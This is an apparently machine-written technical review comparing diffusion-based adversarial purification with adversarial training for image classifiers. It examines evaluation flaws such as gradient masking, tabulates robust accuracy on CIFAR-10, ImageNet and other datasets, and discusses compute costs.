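Nie and colleagues reported 71.3 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, using WRN-70-16, a Wide-ResNet with 70 layers, as the classifier. The best adversarially trained network of the same design had 66.6 percent at the time, so a frozen classifier with a good purifier seemed to have overtaken adversarial training.

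The result depended on how the attack computed its gradients. A white-box attacker has to trace the effect of each pixel through every step of the purifier, and storing all those steps takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) showed that errors in this estimate could make the defense look more robust than it was. They computed gradients through a version of the purification process with fewer, longer steps and averaged them over several random noise draws.

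| Test of DiffPure with WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack with adjoint gradients (2022) | 90.1% | 71.3% |
| AutoAttack in the re-evaluation (2023) | 90.4% | 66.1% |
| PGD with averaged gradients (2023) | 90.4% | 51.1% |
| PGD with exact gradients, 200 steps and 20 draws per step (2025) | 92.5% | 42.2% |

The last row comes from the paper that introduced ADBM, another diffusion purifier. The defense was essentially the same in all four tests, but its measured robustness fell by 29 points as the attacks improved.

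AutoAttack normally gives lower accuracies than PGD for adversarially trained networks, but it gives higher accuracies for DiffPure. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to gradient masking, which keeps AutoAttack from exploiting the purifier's weaknesses. Using AutoAttack to evaluate both defenses therefore favors purification.

### Does randomness count as robustness?

An attacker who also knows what noise the purifier will draw can do much more damage. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Liu and colleagues in which this knowledge lowered a DiffPure-style defense to 16.8 percent robust accuracy. A version that adds no fresh noise while denoising fell to 5 percent. The purifier's average behavior is the same whether or not the attacker knows the noise, so most of the measured protection came from the attacker's uncertainty about it.

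A defender can object that real attackers cannot predict fresh random numbers. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that assuming they can may be less practical, but value this setting because it gives a reliable lower bound. The objection is weaker when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If an adversarial image is still misclassified after purification 30 percent of the time, a test with one attempt will usually count the defense as successful, but an attacker with ten independent attempts has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

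*DiffHammer* (2024) included repeated attack attempts in its evaluation. It also found that averaging gradients over random purifications of an image can weaken an attack. Some purifications are easier to fool than others, and the average can obscure the direction that works against them. The attack in *DiffHammer* concentrates on these vulnerable purifications and needed only 10 to 30 iterations to be effective.

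*DiffBreak* (2025) questions the original explanation of why purification works, which is that the diffusion model returns the input to the distribution of clean images. It argues that a white-box attack can steer the diffusion model itself into producing an image that the classifier mislabels. It also attributes some of the robustness reported earlier to faulty gradient calculations and to tests that purified each adversarial image only once.

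A majority vote over several purified copies reduces the resubmission problem. With 11 copies and a 30 percent chance of error on each, the majority is wrong only about 8 percent of the time. But voting helps only while the attacker fools fewer than half of the purifications. *DiffBreak* reports that voting partially improved robustness, but that a stronger attack with broader, structured changes to the image also defeated the vote. Some of these attacks limit a measure of visual similarity instead of an l-infinity norm, so their success rates can't be directly converted to robust accuracy at 8/255.

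### Preserving the relationships within an image

Researchers have responded with newer purifiers that clean the image differently. AMRM-Pure uses a model that learns to fill in hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. Dou and colleagues found that small adversarial changes disrupt how the model relates patches to one another and make its reconstructions much worse. The defense therefore adjusts the input in small steps to lower the reconstruction error, keeps the total adjustment within a limit, and then gives the result to the classifier.

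In the strongest version of this defense, Dou and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion-based purifier with a classification loss. With WRN-28-10, a 28-layer Wide-ResNet, it had 93.1 percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. At an l-infinity budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 75.8 percent under AutoAttack but 62.1 percent under PGD with exact gradients, which used 200 steps and 20 random draws per step. Without fine-tuning, accuracy under the same PGD attack was 50.6 percent.

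Dou and colleagues used AutoAttack to compare the defense with adversarial training, although they say elsewhere in the paper that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defenses. The table shows both of their measurements alongside the result for the best adversarially trained network in their comparison. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

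| Dataset | Adversarial training, AutoAttack | AMRM-Pure, AutoAttack | AMRM-Pure, PGD with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.4% | 75.8% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.7% | 40.1% | 29.9% |
| SVHN | 61.9% | 66.1% | 55.9% |

Purification beats adversarial training on all three datasets under AutoAttack but falls behind on all three under the stronger test. On CIFAR-10, the gap in the stronger test is too small to be meaningful because Dou and colleagues attacked only 512 images. On the other two datasets, adversarial training is about 6 points ahead. However, the adversarially trained networks used a million extra training images, which AMRM-Pure did not need.

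### Adding much more noise

NADD adds far more noise than DiffPure, then prevents the reverse process from changing the image's class. At each early reverse step, it pulls the image towards a random point near the original input. The point lies in a region that Nguyen and colleagues describe as a ring, neither too close to the input nor too far from it.

The input may be adversarial, so this correction could also restore the perturbation. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the correction on to the end, robust accuracy fell almost to zero. NADD therefore stops the correction while some noise remains, and the diffusion model finishes without it. NADD also adds fresh noise during the reverse process.

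With WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, NADD had 90.2 percent clean accuracy. At an l-infinity budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 71.1 percent under AutoAttack and 59.5 percent under PGD with averaged gradients. The purifier uses few enough steps that an attacker can compute full gradients through them, which makes the PGD figure more credible than DiffPure's early results. However, Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks designed around the correction step to future work.

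On ImageNet, NADD reached 76.2 percent clean accuracy and 44.2 percent robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. Nguyen and colleagues wrongly call this a record for both purification and adversarial training. The best adversarially trained network in their comparison had 39.1 percent robust accuracy, but RobustBench has listed networks with almost 60 percent since 2023. Those networks are larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. NADD's ImageNet figure also comes only from AutoAttack, the more lenient test for purifiers.

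### Removing the randomness

PurSAMERE avoids the dispute over random noise by making purification deterministic. It searches near the input for an image that a generative model can reconstruct well from noisy copies. The noise is fixed in advance and known to the attacker. The search favors images whose neighbors are also easy to reconstruct, because a single image that reconstructs well among neighbors that don't may only reflect an error in the generative model.

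The size of the search region controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Hoang and colleagues tested three l2 radii on CIFAR-10 with a 20-step attack at an l-infinity budget of 8/255:

| Search radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% | 48.2% |
| 2.5 | 88.5% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 69.1% |

On 1,000 images, with the largest radius and a 200-step attack, PurSAMERE had 84.6 percent clean accuracy and 67.9 percent robust accuracy. Its classifier, a WRN-28-10, was trained on both ordinary and purified images, so PurSAMERE is not a pure reconstruction defense. The results don't show how it would perform with a frozen classifier.

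The attack is the weaker part of the evidence. Hoang and colleagues used the simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation, which assumes that the purifier barely changes the image. But PurSAMERE may move an image by an l2 distance of 3, compared with at most 1.74 under the attack's l-infinity budget. Their table also compares this result with figures for DiffPure and ADBM that Dou and colleagues describe as coming from exact gradients. The 67.9 percent is an upper limit on the defense's robustness until someone tests it with better gradients.

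### A claim of 92 percent

In *MANI-Pure*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report much higher accuracies than anyone else. Their defense splits an image into frequencies, from broad shapes to fine detail, and adds more noise to the frequencies where the image is weak. During the reverse process, it keeps the strength of the input's low frequencies. The frozen classifier is CLIP, a large model trained on images paired with text.

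On CIFAR-10, the defense had 94.1 percent clean accuracy and 92.2 percent robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, it had 73.1 percent clean accuracy and 68.9 percent robust accuracy. Huang and colleagues claim the highest robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard, but RobustBench's rules exclude randomized defenses like theirs.

Their result for DiffPure is a reason to doubt that their attacks were strong enough. They measured a robust accuracy of 85.4 percent under AutoAttack and 85.6 percent under PGD, only about a point below DiffPure's clean accuracy of 86.5 percent. Other groups found between 42 and 51 percent with PGD at the same budget. The different classifier is unlikely to explain the gap, since CLIP without a purifier scored zero under AutoAttack. Their PGD attack ran for only ten steps, compared with 200 in the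 tests of AMRM-Pure and NADD.

MANI-Pure also relies on the observation that common attacks mostly change high frequencies. An attacker could try to put the perturbation in the low frequencies that it preserves, much as Carlini and Wagner did with the components that PCA kept.

### Which results are comparable

The fairest available comparison uses the lowest robust accuracy that each defense's developers reported, since an attacker can choose the best attack. That figure usually comes from AutoAttack for adversarially trained networks and from PGD with exact gradients averaged over the noise for diffusion purifiers. The table covers CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

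| Defense | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Lowest robust accuracy | Comparable with adversarial training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with generated images (2023) | WRN-28-10 | 91.1% | 63.4% | Baseline |
| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned | WRN-28-10 | 93.1% | 62.1% | Yes, roughly |
| NADD | WRN-28-10 | 90.2% | 59.5% | Yes, roughly |
| PurSAMERE | WRN-28-10 | 84.6% | 67.9% | No, approximate gradients |
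| MANI-Pure | CLIP | 94.1% | 88.7% | No, short attacks and another classifier |

On this evidence, the best purifier comes close to the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network of the same design and has slightly higher clean accuracy, but it remains well behind the 73.7 percent robust accuracy of the largest adversarially trained network. A larger classifier may not close that gap. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced WRN-28-10 with WRN-70-16, NADD gained only half a point under PGD, while one adversarial training method in their comparison gained almost 3 points under AutoAttack. A better classifier doesn't remove the purifier's errors, whereas an adversarially trained network can use the extra capacity to fit the attacked images.

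Purification does better at the l2 budget of 0.5. Lee and Kim's defense, which repeats purification eight times, had 83.6 percent robust accuracy with WRN-28-10 under PGD and more under AutoAttack. The best adversarially trained WRN-28-10 in the same comparison had 78.8 percent. Newer adversarially trained networks have caught up, with two scoring 84.0 and 86.0 percent under AutoAttack in tests by Huang and colleagues, though these networks may be larger. The two approaches are therefore nearly level at this budget, if Lee and Kim's result holds up against attacks that use the exact gradients, which reduced DiffPure's l-infinity score.

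### Attacks that transfer between purifiers

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a defender gains security by keeping the choice of purifier secret. Using 500 ImageNet-style images, they computed attacks through a fast diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then ran the attacked images through eight other purifiers. The attacker could not query these other purifiers or use their gradients, but did know the frozen ResNet-50 that classified every purifier's output.

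At an l-infinity budget of 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4 percent of the time on average, or 79.5 percent excluding the classifier with no purifier. The success rate was 63.6 percent against DiffPure, 82.2 percent against JPEG compression and 96.2 percent against a simple blur with added noise.

Sharing the classifier must have helped the attacker, but it doesn't explain the whole result. When Wang and colleagues computed the attacks through a simple averaging filter, with the same classifier, only 7.4 percent succeeded against DiffPure. An attack that ignored the surrogate purifier's gradient succeeded 15.8 percent of the time. The attacker needs both a suitable purifier and a good gradient through it. The second result also suggests that PurSAMERE's tests may overstate its robustness, since its developers used the same kind of approximation.

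To explain the transfer, Wang and colleagues measured how each purifier's output responded to small random changes in the image. The purifiers remained sensitive in overlapping regions, even though some used filters and others used diffusion models. Perturbations in those regions can survive several kinds of purification. The overlap also weakens a defense that switches among purifiers at random, because the attacker may not need to know which one it will use.

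Adversarially trained classifiers resisted attacks much better in the same study. Attacks computed on one of four such networks fooled another only 5.8 percent of the time on average. Even with full access to the network, PGD attacks succeeded on only 14 to 42 percent of images. Attacks on DiffPure made without access to its parameters therefore succeeded more often than white-box attacks on any of the adversarially trained networks. The comparison is rough, because those networks had different designs from the frozen ResNet-50 and the PGD attack on them ran for only ten steps. Wang and colleagues warn that stronger attacks may expose shared weaknesses in adversarially trained networks too.

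A secret purifier therefore offers limited protection when a company adds it to a public classifier, because an attacker can use the same classifier to prepare the attack.

### When the attack uses another norm

Purification's advantage is clearest when the attacker uses a norm that the defender did not train for. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 prevents any pixel value from changing by more than 0.031. An l2 budget of 1 allows an attacker to change 25 values by 0.2 each, more than six times that limit. If a network is trained only on l-infinity attacks, its training examples include no changes that large.

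In the original DiffPure paper, Nie and colleagues compared their defense with a ResNet-50 that another group had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, using l-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255. The network's robust accuracy was 49.0 percent against the same kind of attack, but 19.2 percent against l2 attacks with a budget of 1 and 4.8 percent against attacks that slightly bend the image. DiffPure scored 70.0, 70.9 and 55.0 percent in the same tests.

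Those DiffPure figures came before the stronger evaluations, but the advantage did not disappear when the attacks improved. Hoang and colleagues list later results for DiffPure and ADBM in three norms, with budgets of 8/255 in l-infinity, 12 in l1 and 1 in l2:

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | l-infinity | l1 | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 53.5% | 63.3% |

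DiffPure's 60.8 percent at the l2 budget of 1 is still about three times the 19.2 percent of the network trained on l-infinity attacks. The classifiers differ, and a modern adversarially trained network would probably do better than the older one, but it is hard to attribute such a large gap to the classifier alone. PurSAMERE's results were also similar across the norms, at 67.9, 66.9 and 63.9 percent, although the same doubts about its attack apply.

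DiffPure's advantage comes from training its diffusion model only on clean images, so the training does not favor one norm over another. Adversarial training makes a model robust only in the ways the developer specifies. The developer can include several norms but must choose them in advance.

Purifiers still depend somewhat on the norm, because the best settings can differ from one norm to another. For NADD, robustness to l2 attacks peaked when the correction stopped at a noise level of 0.434, while robustness to l-infinity attacks kept improving beyond that level. Nguyen and colleagues recommend 0.585 for l-infinity attacks. A defender who doesn't know which norm to expect has to choose one setting for both.

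## What does each choice cost, and does it help to combine them?

The best purifiers come close to the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks of the same design, so the choice between them may depend on computation. Retraining takes a lot of computation once, before the classifier goes into use, while reconstruction adds some for every input. Both usually lower accuracy on clean inputs.

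### The cost of PCA

Bhagoji and colleagues estimate that finding the principal components takes on the order of d²n + d³ operations, where d is the number of values in each input and n is the number of training inputs. The first term is for building the covariance matrix and the second is for finding its eigenvectors. For MNIST, this comes to

784² × 60,000 + 784³ ≈ 36.9 billion + 0.5 billion = 37.4 billion.

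The defender does this once. After that, converting an image to k coordinates takes dk multiplications, or 784 × 40 = 31,360 for 40 components.

Without a defense, the tested network, which has two hidden layers of 100 neurons, needs 89,400 multiplications per image. Retraining on 40 coordinates reduces that number by shrinking the first layer. Reconstruction increases it because it keeps the full network and also has to convert the coordinates back into an image.

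| Defense | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|
| None | 89,400 |
| Retraining on 40 coordinates | 31,360 + 15,000 = 46,360 |
| Reconstruction with 40 components | 2 × 31,360 + 89,400 = 152,120 |

Retraining therefore nearly halves the work per image, and reconstruction adds 70 percent. A defender who has the network's weights can avoid the extra work. The projection and the network's first layer are both linear, so the defender can combine them into a single matrix of the original size.

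Training the network takes far more computation than PCA. Training went through the 60,000 images 500 times. If training on an image once takes three times as many operations as classifying it, training on 40 coordinates takes about 1.4 trillion operations, 36 times as many as finding the components. Training on the full images takes about 8 trillion.

PCA takes little compute here only because the digits are small. For colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, the d³ term is about 7 million times as large.

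The loss of clean accuracy depends on the data. With 70 components, the neural network scored 97.52 percent on MNIST, up from 97.47 percent without the defense. An SVM with the same number of components lost 2.3 percentage points on the smartphone motion data.

### Training once or purifying every image

Adversarial training multiplies the computation needed for training. With ten PGD steps per image, each training step needs ten gradient calculations for the attack and one for the parameters, or 11 times the usual work. The finished network classifies images as fast as an ordinary network of the same design.

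Diffusion purification has the opposite pattern. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reports that DiffPure took 2.22 seconds to purify each small CIFAR-10 image on one graphics processor, about 6,000 times as long as the 0.00036 seconds CLIP took to classify an image on the same hardware.

Faster purifiers avoid the long denoising loop. *DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) uses a consistency model, which is related to a diffusion model but is trained to turn a noisy image into a clean one in one or a few steps. The defense compresses the image into an internal representation, adds noise, removes it with the consistency model and converts the result back into an image. A map of the edges in the input helps preserve detail.

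The table gives their figures for DBLP and other defenses, including OSCP, an earlier purifier based on the same idea. The times are for ImageNet. The classifiers are a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a WRN-70-16 for CIFAR-10.

| Defense | Time to purify one image | Clean accuracy, ImageNet | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80.6% | 96.4% |
| Adversarial training with generated images | None | Not given | 93.3% |
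| DiffPure | About 53 seconds | 68.2% | 92.5% |
| OSCP | About 0.8 seconds | 77.6% | Not given |
| DBLP | About 0.2 seconds | 78.2% | 94.8% |

A service that receives a million images a day would need about 610 processors to purify them with DiffPure and about three with DBLP, if each processor handles one image at a time. Suppose adversarial training takes an extra 1,000 hours on one such processor. DiffPure would take as long to purify 68,000 images, and DBLP to purify 18 million. A fast purifier can therefore use less computing time than adversarial training if the classifier processes few images.

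DBLP also takes compute to train. Its developers trained the purifier for 20,000 steps on four images at a time and attacked each image with 100 steps of PGD against a ResNet-50, for a total of 8 million attack steps.

The evidence for DBLP's speed is stronger than the evidence for its robustness. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues report 75.6 percent robust accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack at an l-infinity budget of 4/255, and 74.2 percent under a 200-step attack at 8/255, a drop of only 1.4 points for twice the budget. Yet a ten-step attack that uses a diffusion model to shape its changes lowered accuracy at 8/255 to 63.0 percent. Such a short attack would be unlikely to beat a thorough 200-step one, so the PGD tests were probably too weak. Huang and colleagues do not specify whether they computed the PGD gradients through the purifier.

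Slow purification also makes a defense slow to test. An attack with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step runs the purifier 4,000 times per image. At 53 seconds per run, one ImageNet image would take about two and a half days, not counting the gradient calculations. Researchers can process images in batches or use a shortened purifier, but they often settle for weaker attacks instead.

### When retraining is not an option

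A company that uses another firm's model through an online service can change only the images it submits, not the model's parameters. Salman and colleagues worked this way when they put denoisers in front of four commercial services. A company that has the model but lacks the labelled data to retrain it can still use PCA reconstruction, which needs only unlabelled examples. It can also use a diffusion purifier with a generative model that someone else trained on similar images.

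Not every purifier keeps this advantage. Training DBLP requires labels and gradients from a classifier, which an online service normally doesn't provide. A defender could train the purifier on a substitute classifier. Huang and colleagues trained DBLP against a ResNet-50 and used it with other networks. Under the ten-step diffusion attack, accuracy was 59.4 percent with a ResNet-152 but 38.2 percent with a vision transformer. DiffPure did worse with both, at 49.4 and 16.6 percent, so the low score with the transformer isn't due only to training against a different classifier.

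### Robust fine-tuning of CLIP

Some models are too large or too general for a defender to retrain from scratch. CLIP, for example, learned from 400 million captioned images. It turns an image and a caption each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how closely the directions of the two embeddings match. To classify an image, it compares it with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the best match, so it can work with classes that nobody chose in advance.

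A defender can still fine-tune CLIP, as TeCoA and FARE do by continuing its training on adversarial versions of ImageNet images. Zhang and colleagues compared both with the original model on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, including photographs of cars, flowers and pets. The robustness figures are for an l-infinity budget of 4/255, the same as in the fine-tuning.

| Model | Clean accuracy, ImageNet | Robust accuracy, ImageNet | Average clean accuracy, other datasets | Average robust accuracy, other datasets |
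|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9% | 0% | 73.1% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

TeCoA lost no clean accuracy on ImageNet, the dataset used for fine-tuning, but lost 19 points on the other datasets. Testing only on ImageNet would have missed this loss. The losses varied by dataset. On a dataset of car models, clean accuracy fell from 77.9 percent to 37.9 percent with TeCoA and 63.8 percent with FARE. On STL-10, a simple dataset with ten classes, it fell from 99.3 percent to 93.4 percent with TeCoA and 96.0 percent with FARE.

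The robustness is also limited to roughly the perturbation budget used in training. On CIFAR-10, TeCoA and FARE had 37.1 and 34.6 percent robust accuracy at 4/255, but 10.0 and 8.5 percent at 8/255 in a test with a different attack.

### Purifying CLIP without retraining it

CLIPure was supposed to avoid these losses by leaving CLIP's parameters alone. It changes the embedding rather than the image, so it is not strictly a reconstruction defense, but it has the same practical appeal. It comes in two versions, each of which adjusts the direction of the embedding in ten steps:

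- CLIPure-Cos moves it towards the embedding of a caption with no class in it, "a photo of a."
- CLIPure-Diff uses a diffusion model of CLIP embeddings to move it towards those of typical images.

CLIPure-Cos took only 1.14 times as long as CLIP alone, while CLIPure-Diff took 28 times as long. In the original tests, CLIPure-Cos averaged 73.2 percent clean accuracy and 67.4 percent robust accuracy at 4/255 across the 13 datasets, and its robust accuracy was more than twice FARE's. Those results would have made purification the obvious choice for CLIP, but they did not hold.

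Zhang and colleagues have since withdrawn the robustness claims. Each purification step follows a gradient, so an attacker has to calculate the gradient of a gradient to trace a pixel's effect. A software setting in their tests left out that calculation, which sent the attacks in misleading directions and made the defense look robust because of gradient masking.

Square Attack uses only the model's output scores, not its gradients. Under this attack, at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CLIPure-Cos had 3.3 percent robust accuracy, about the same as the 4.1 percent of CLIP with no defense. CLIPure-Diff kept 74.6 percent, but its robust accuracy fell to 0.1 percent under backward pass differentiable approximation.

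Their explanation is that CLIPure-Cos barely purified anything. The gradient of cosine similarity is always at right angles to the embedding, and the step size was very large, so each step swung the embedding far to one side and the next swung it back. After ten steps the embedding was close to its original direction, so clean images kept their correct labels and adversarial images kept their wrong ones. High clean accuracy after purification can therefore mean that the purifier has little effect.

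Robust fine-tuning is the better-supported defense for CLIP in this comparison, even though it lowers clean accuracy. MANI-Pure also reported high robustness with a frozen CLIP model, but its PGD attack ran for only ten steps.

### Adding a test-time defense to a robust classifier

A defender who has the resources for both might put a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, hoping that the purifier removes most of the perturbation and the classifier withstands the rest.

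Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine defenses that adjust the input or the model separately for each image, usually by optimization. They compared each defense with its base model, the same classifier without the adjustment. Five of the nine started from a robust classifier. The table shows robust accuracy for these five on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

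| What the defense does to each input | Running time compared with the base | Originally reported | In the re-test | Base alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes its features through a layer that solves a differential equation | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Changes the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Changes the image to raise confidence in the predicted class | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
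| Changes the image until a detector no longer considers it adversarial | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Changes the image to do better on a task that needs no labels | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |

None of the five improved on its base. Four did worse, although the differences of one or two points are small for tests on about 1,000 images. The 5.5-point loss with the detector is less likely to be due to chance.

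The defense that raises confidence could not have helped, because it doesn't change the predicted label. If a classifier wrongly labels an attacked image "cat", the defense only makes it more confident in "cat". But the high confidence flattens the loss, which makes it difficult for an attack to find a useful direction. When Croce and colleagues ran an attack that uses only the predicted label, the defended and undefended classifiers scored exactly the same.

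Such defenses looked better than they were in the original tests partly because many of the attacks were designed against the base model alone. When Croce and colleagues transferred attacks from the base model to the detector-based defense, its accuracy was 56.0 percent, an apparent gain of 6.7 points over the base model. When they attacked the whole defense, its accuracy fell below the base model's.

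Another error came from AutoAttack's default of returning the original image when it fails to fool the base model. It often fails against a robust base, so many of the "attacked" images that researchers passed to the defense were clean. The differential-equation defense scored 60.9 percent on these images, but 52.2 percent when Croce and colleagues transferred the strongest perturbation for every image, whether or not it had fooled the base.

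A purifier can also add to the attacker's changes. The defense that raises the loss over all classes can change each pixel by up to 8/255, the same limit as the attacker's. The image that reaches the classifier can therefore differ from the original by up to 16/255 per pixel, twice the usual limit for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. If the attacker can steer the purifier in a harmful direction, the purifier and classifier together may be weaker than the classifier alone.

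### Test-time defenses on weak classifiers

The other four defenses each started from a classifier with little or no robustness and improved on it, though most of the gains were small. One uses PCA inside a frozen network. It finds the principal components of each layer's output on ordinary images, then moves each new image's outputs closer to those components. Its developers reported about 50 percent robust accuracy against small perturbations of up to 2/255. Croce and colleagues rebuilt it and measured 34.5 percent with attacks computed on the undefended network, but 5.6 percent with an attack that approximated the defense's gradient.

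The largest gain came from a purifier called ADP, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative model. It raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from zero to 33.7 percent, well below the 69.7 percent in its original test. It also took 176 times as long as the classifier alone. Each of the five robust base models scored at least 49 percent with no extra computation at test time. On this evidence, a test-time defense is mainly useful when the defender cannot obtain a robust classifier.

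The detector-based purifier showed the same pattern across datasets. It lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where its base model was fairly robust by the standards of those datasets. On SVHN, with a larger budget of 12/255, it raised robust accuracy from 10.5 to 29.1 percent. But Croce and colleagues trained a classifier that scored more than 40 percent in the same setting using ordinary adversarial training.

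### Training one part to suit the other

A developer can also train the purifier on adversarial images instead of combining two finished defenses. DBLP trains its purifier, a consistency model, to recover the clean image from a noisy one that contains an adversarial perturbation. With ordinary consistency training, the defense had 73.5 percent robust accuracy on ImageNet. Adding the adversarial perturbations raised this to 75.6 percent. Both figures come from the PGD tests that were probably too weak, so the true gain is uncertain.

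AMRM-Pure provides better evidence because its developers attacked it with exact gradients. Fine-tuning its purifier raised its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11.5 points, but only to about the level of adversarial training alone.

Training the classifier on the purifier's output has worked better, at least for certified robustness. Fine-tuning on denoised images produced large gains in certified accuracy, and weak attacks cannot explain these gains because certified accuracy is not measured with attacks.

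MeanSparse improves an adversarially trained network without a purifier. Under AutoAttack, it raised the network's accuracy by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 points on ImageNet. Like PCA, it discards small variations, but in features that adversarial training has already made more robust. That may be why it helped against l-infinity attacks when PCA on the input did not.
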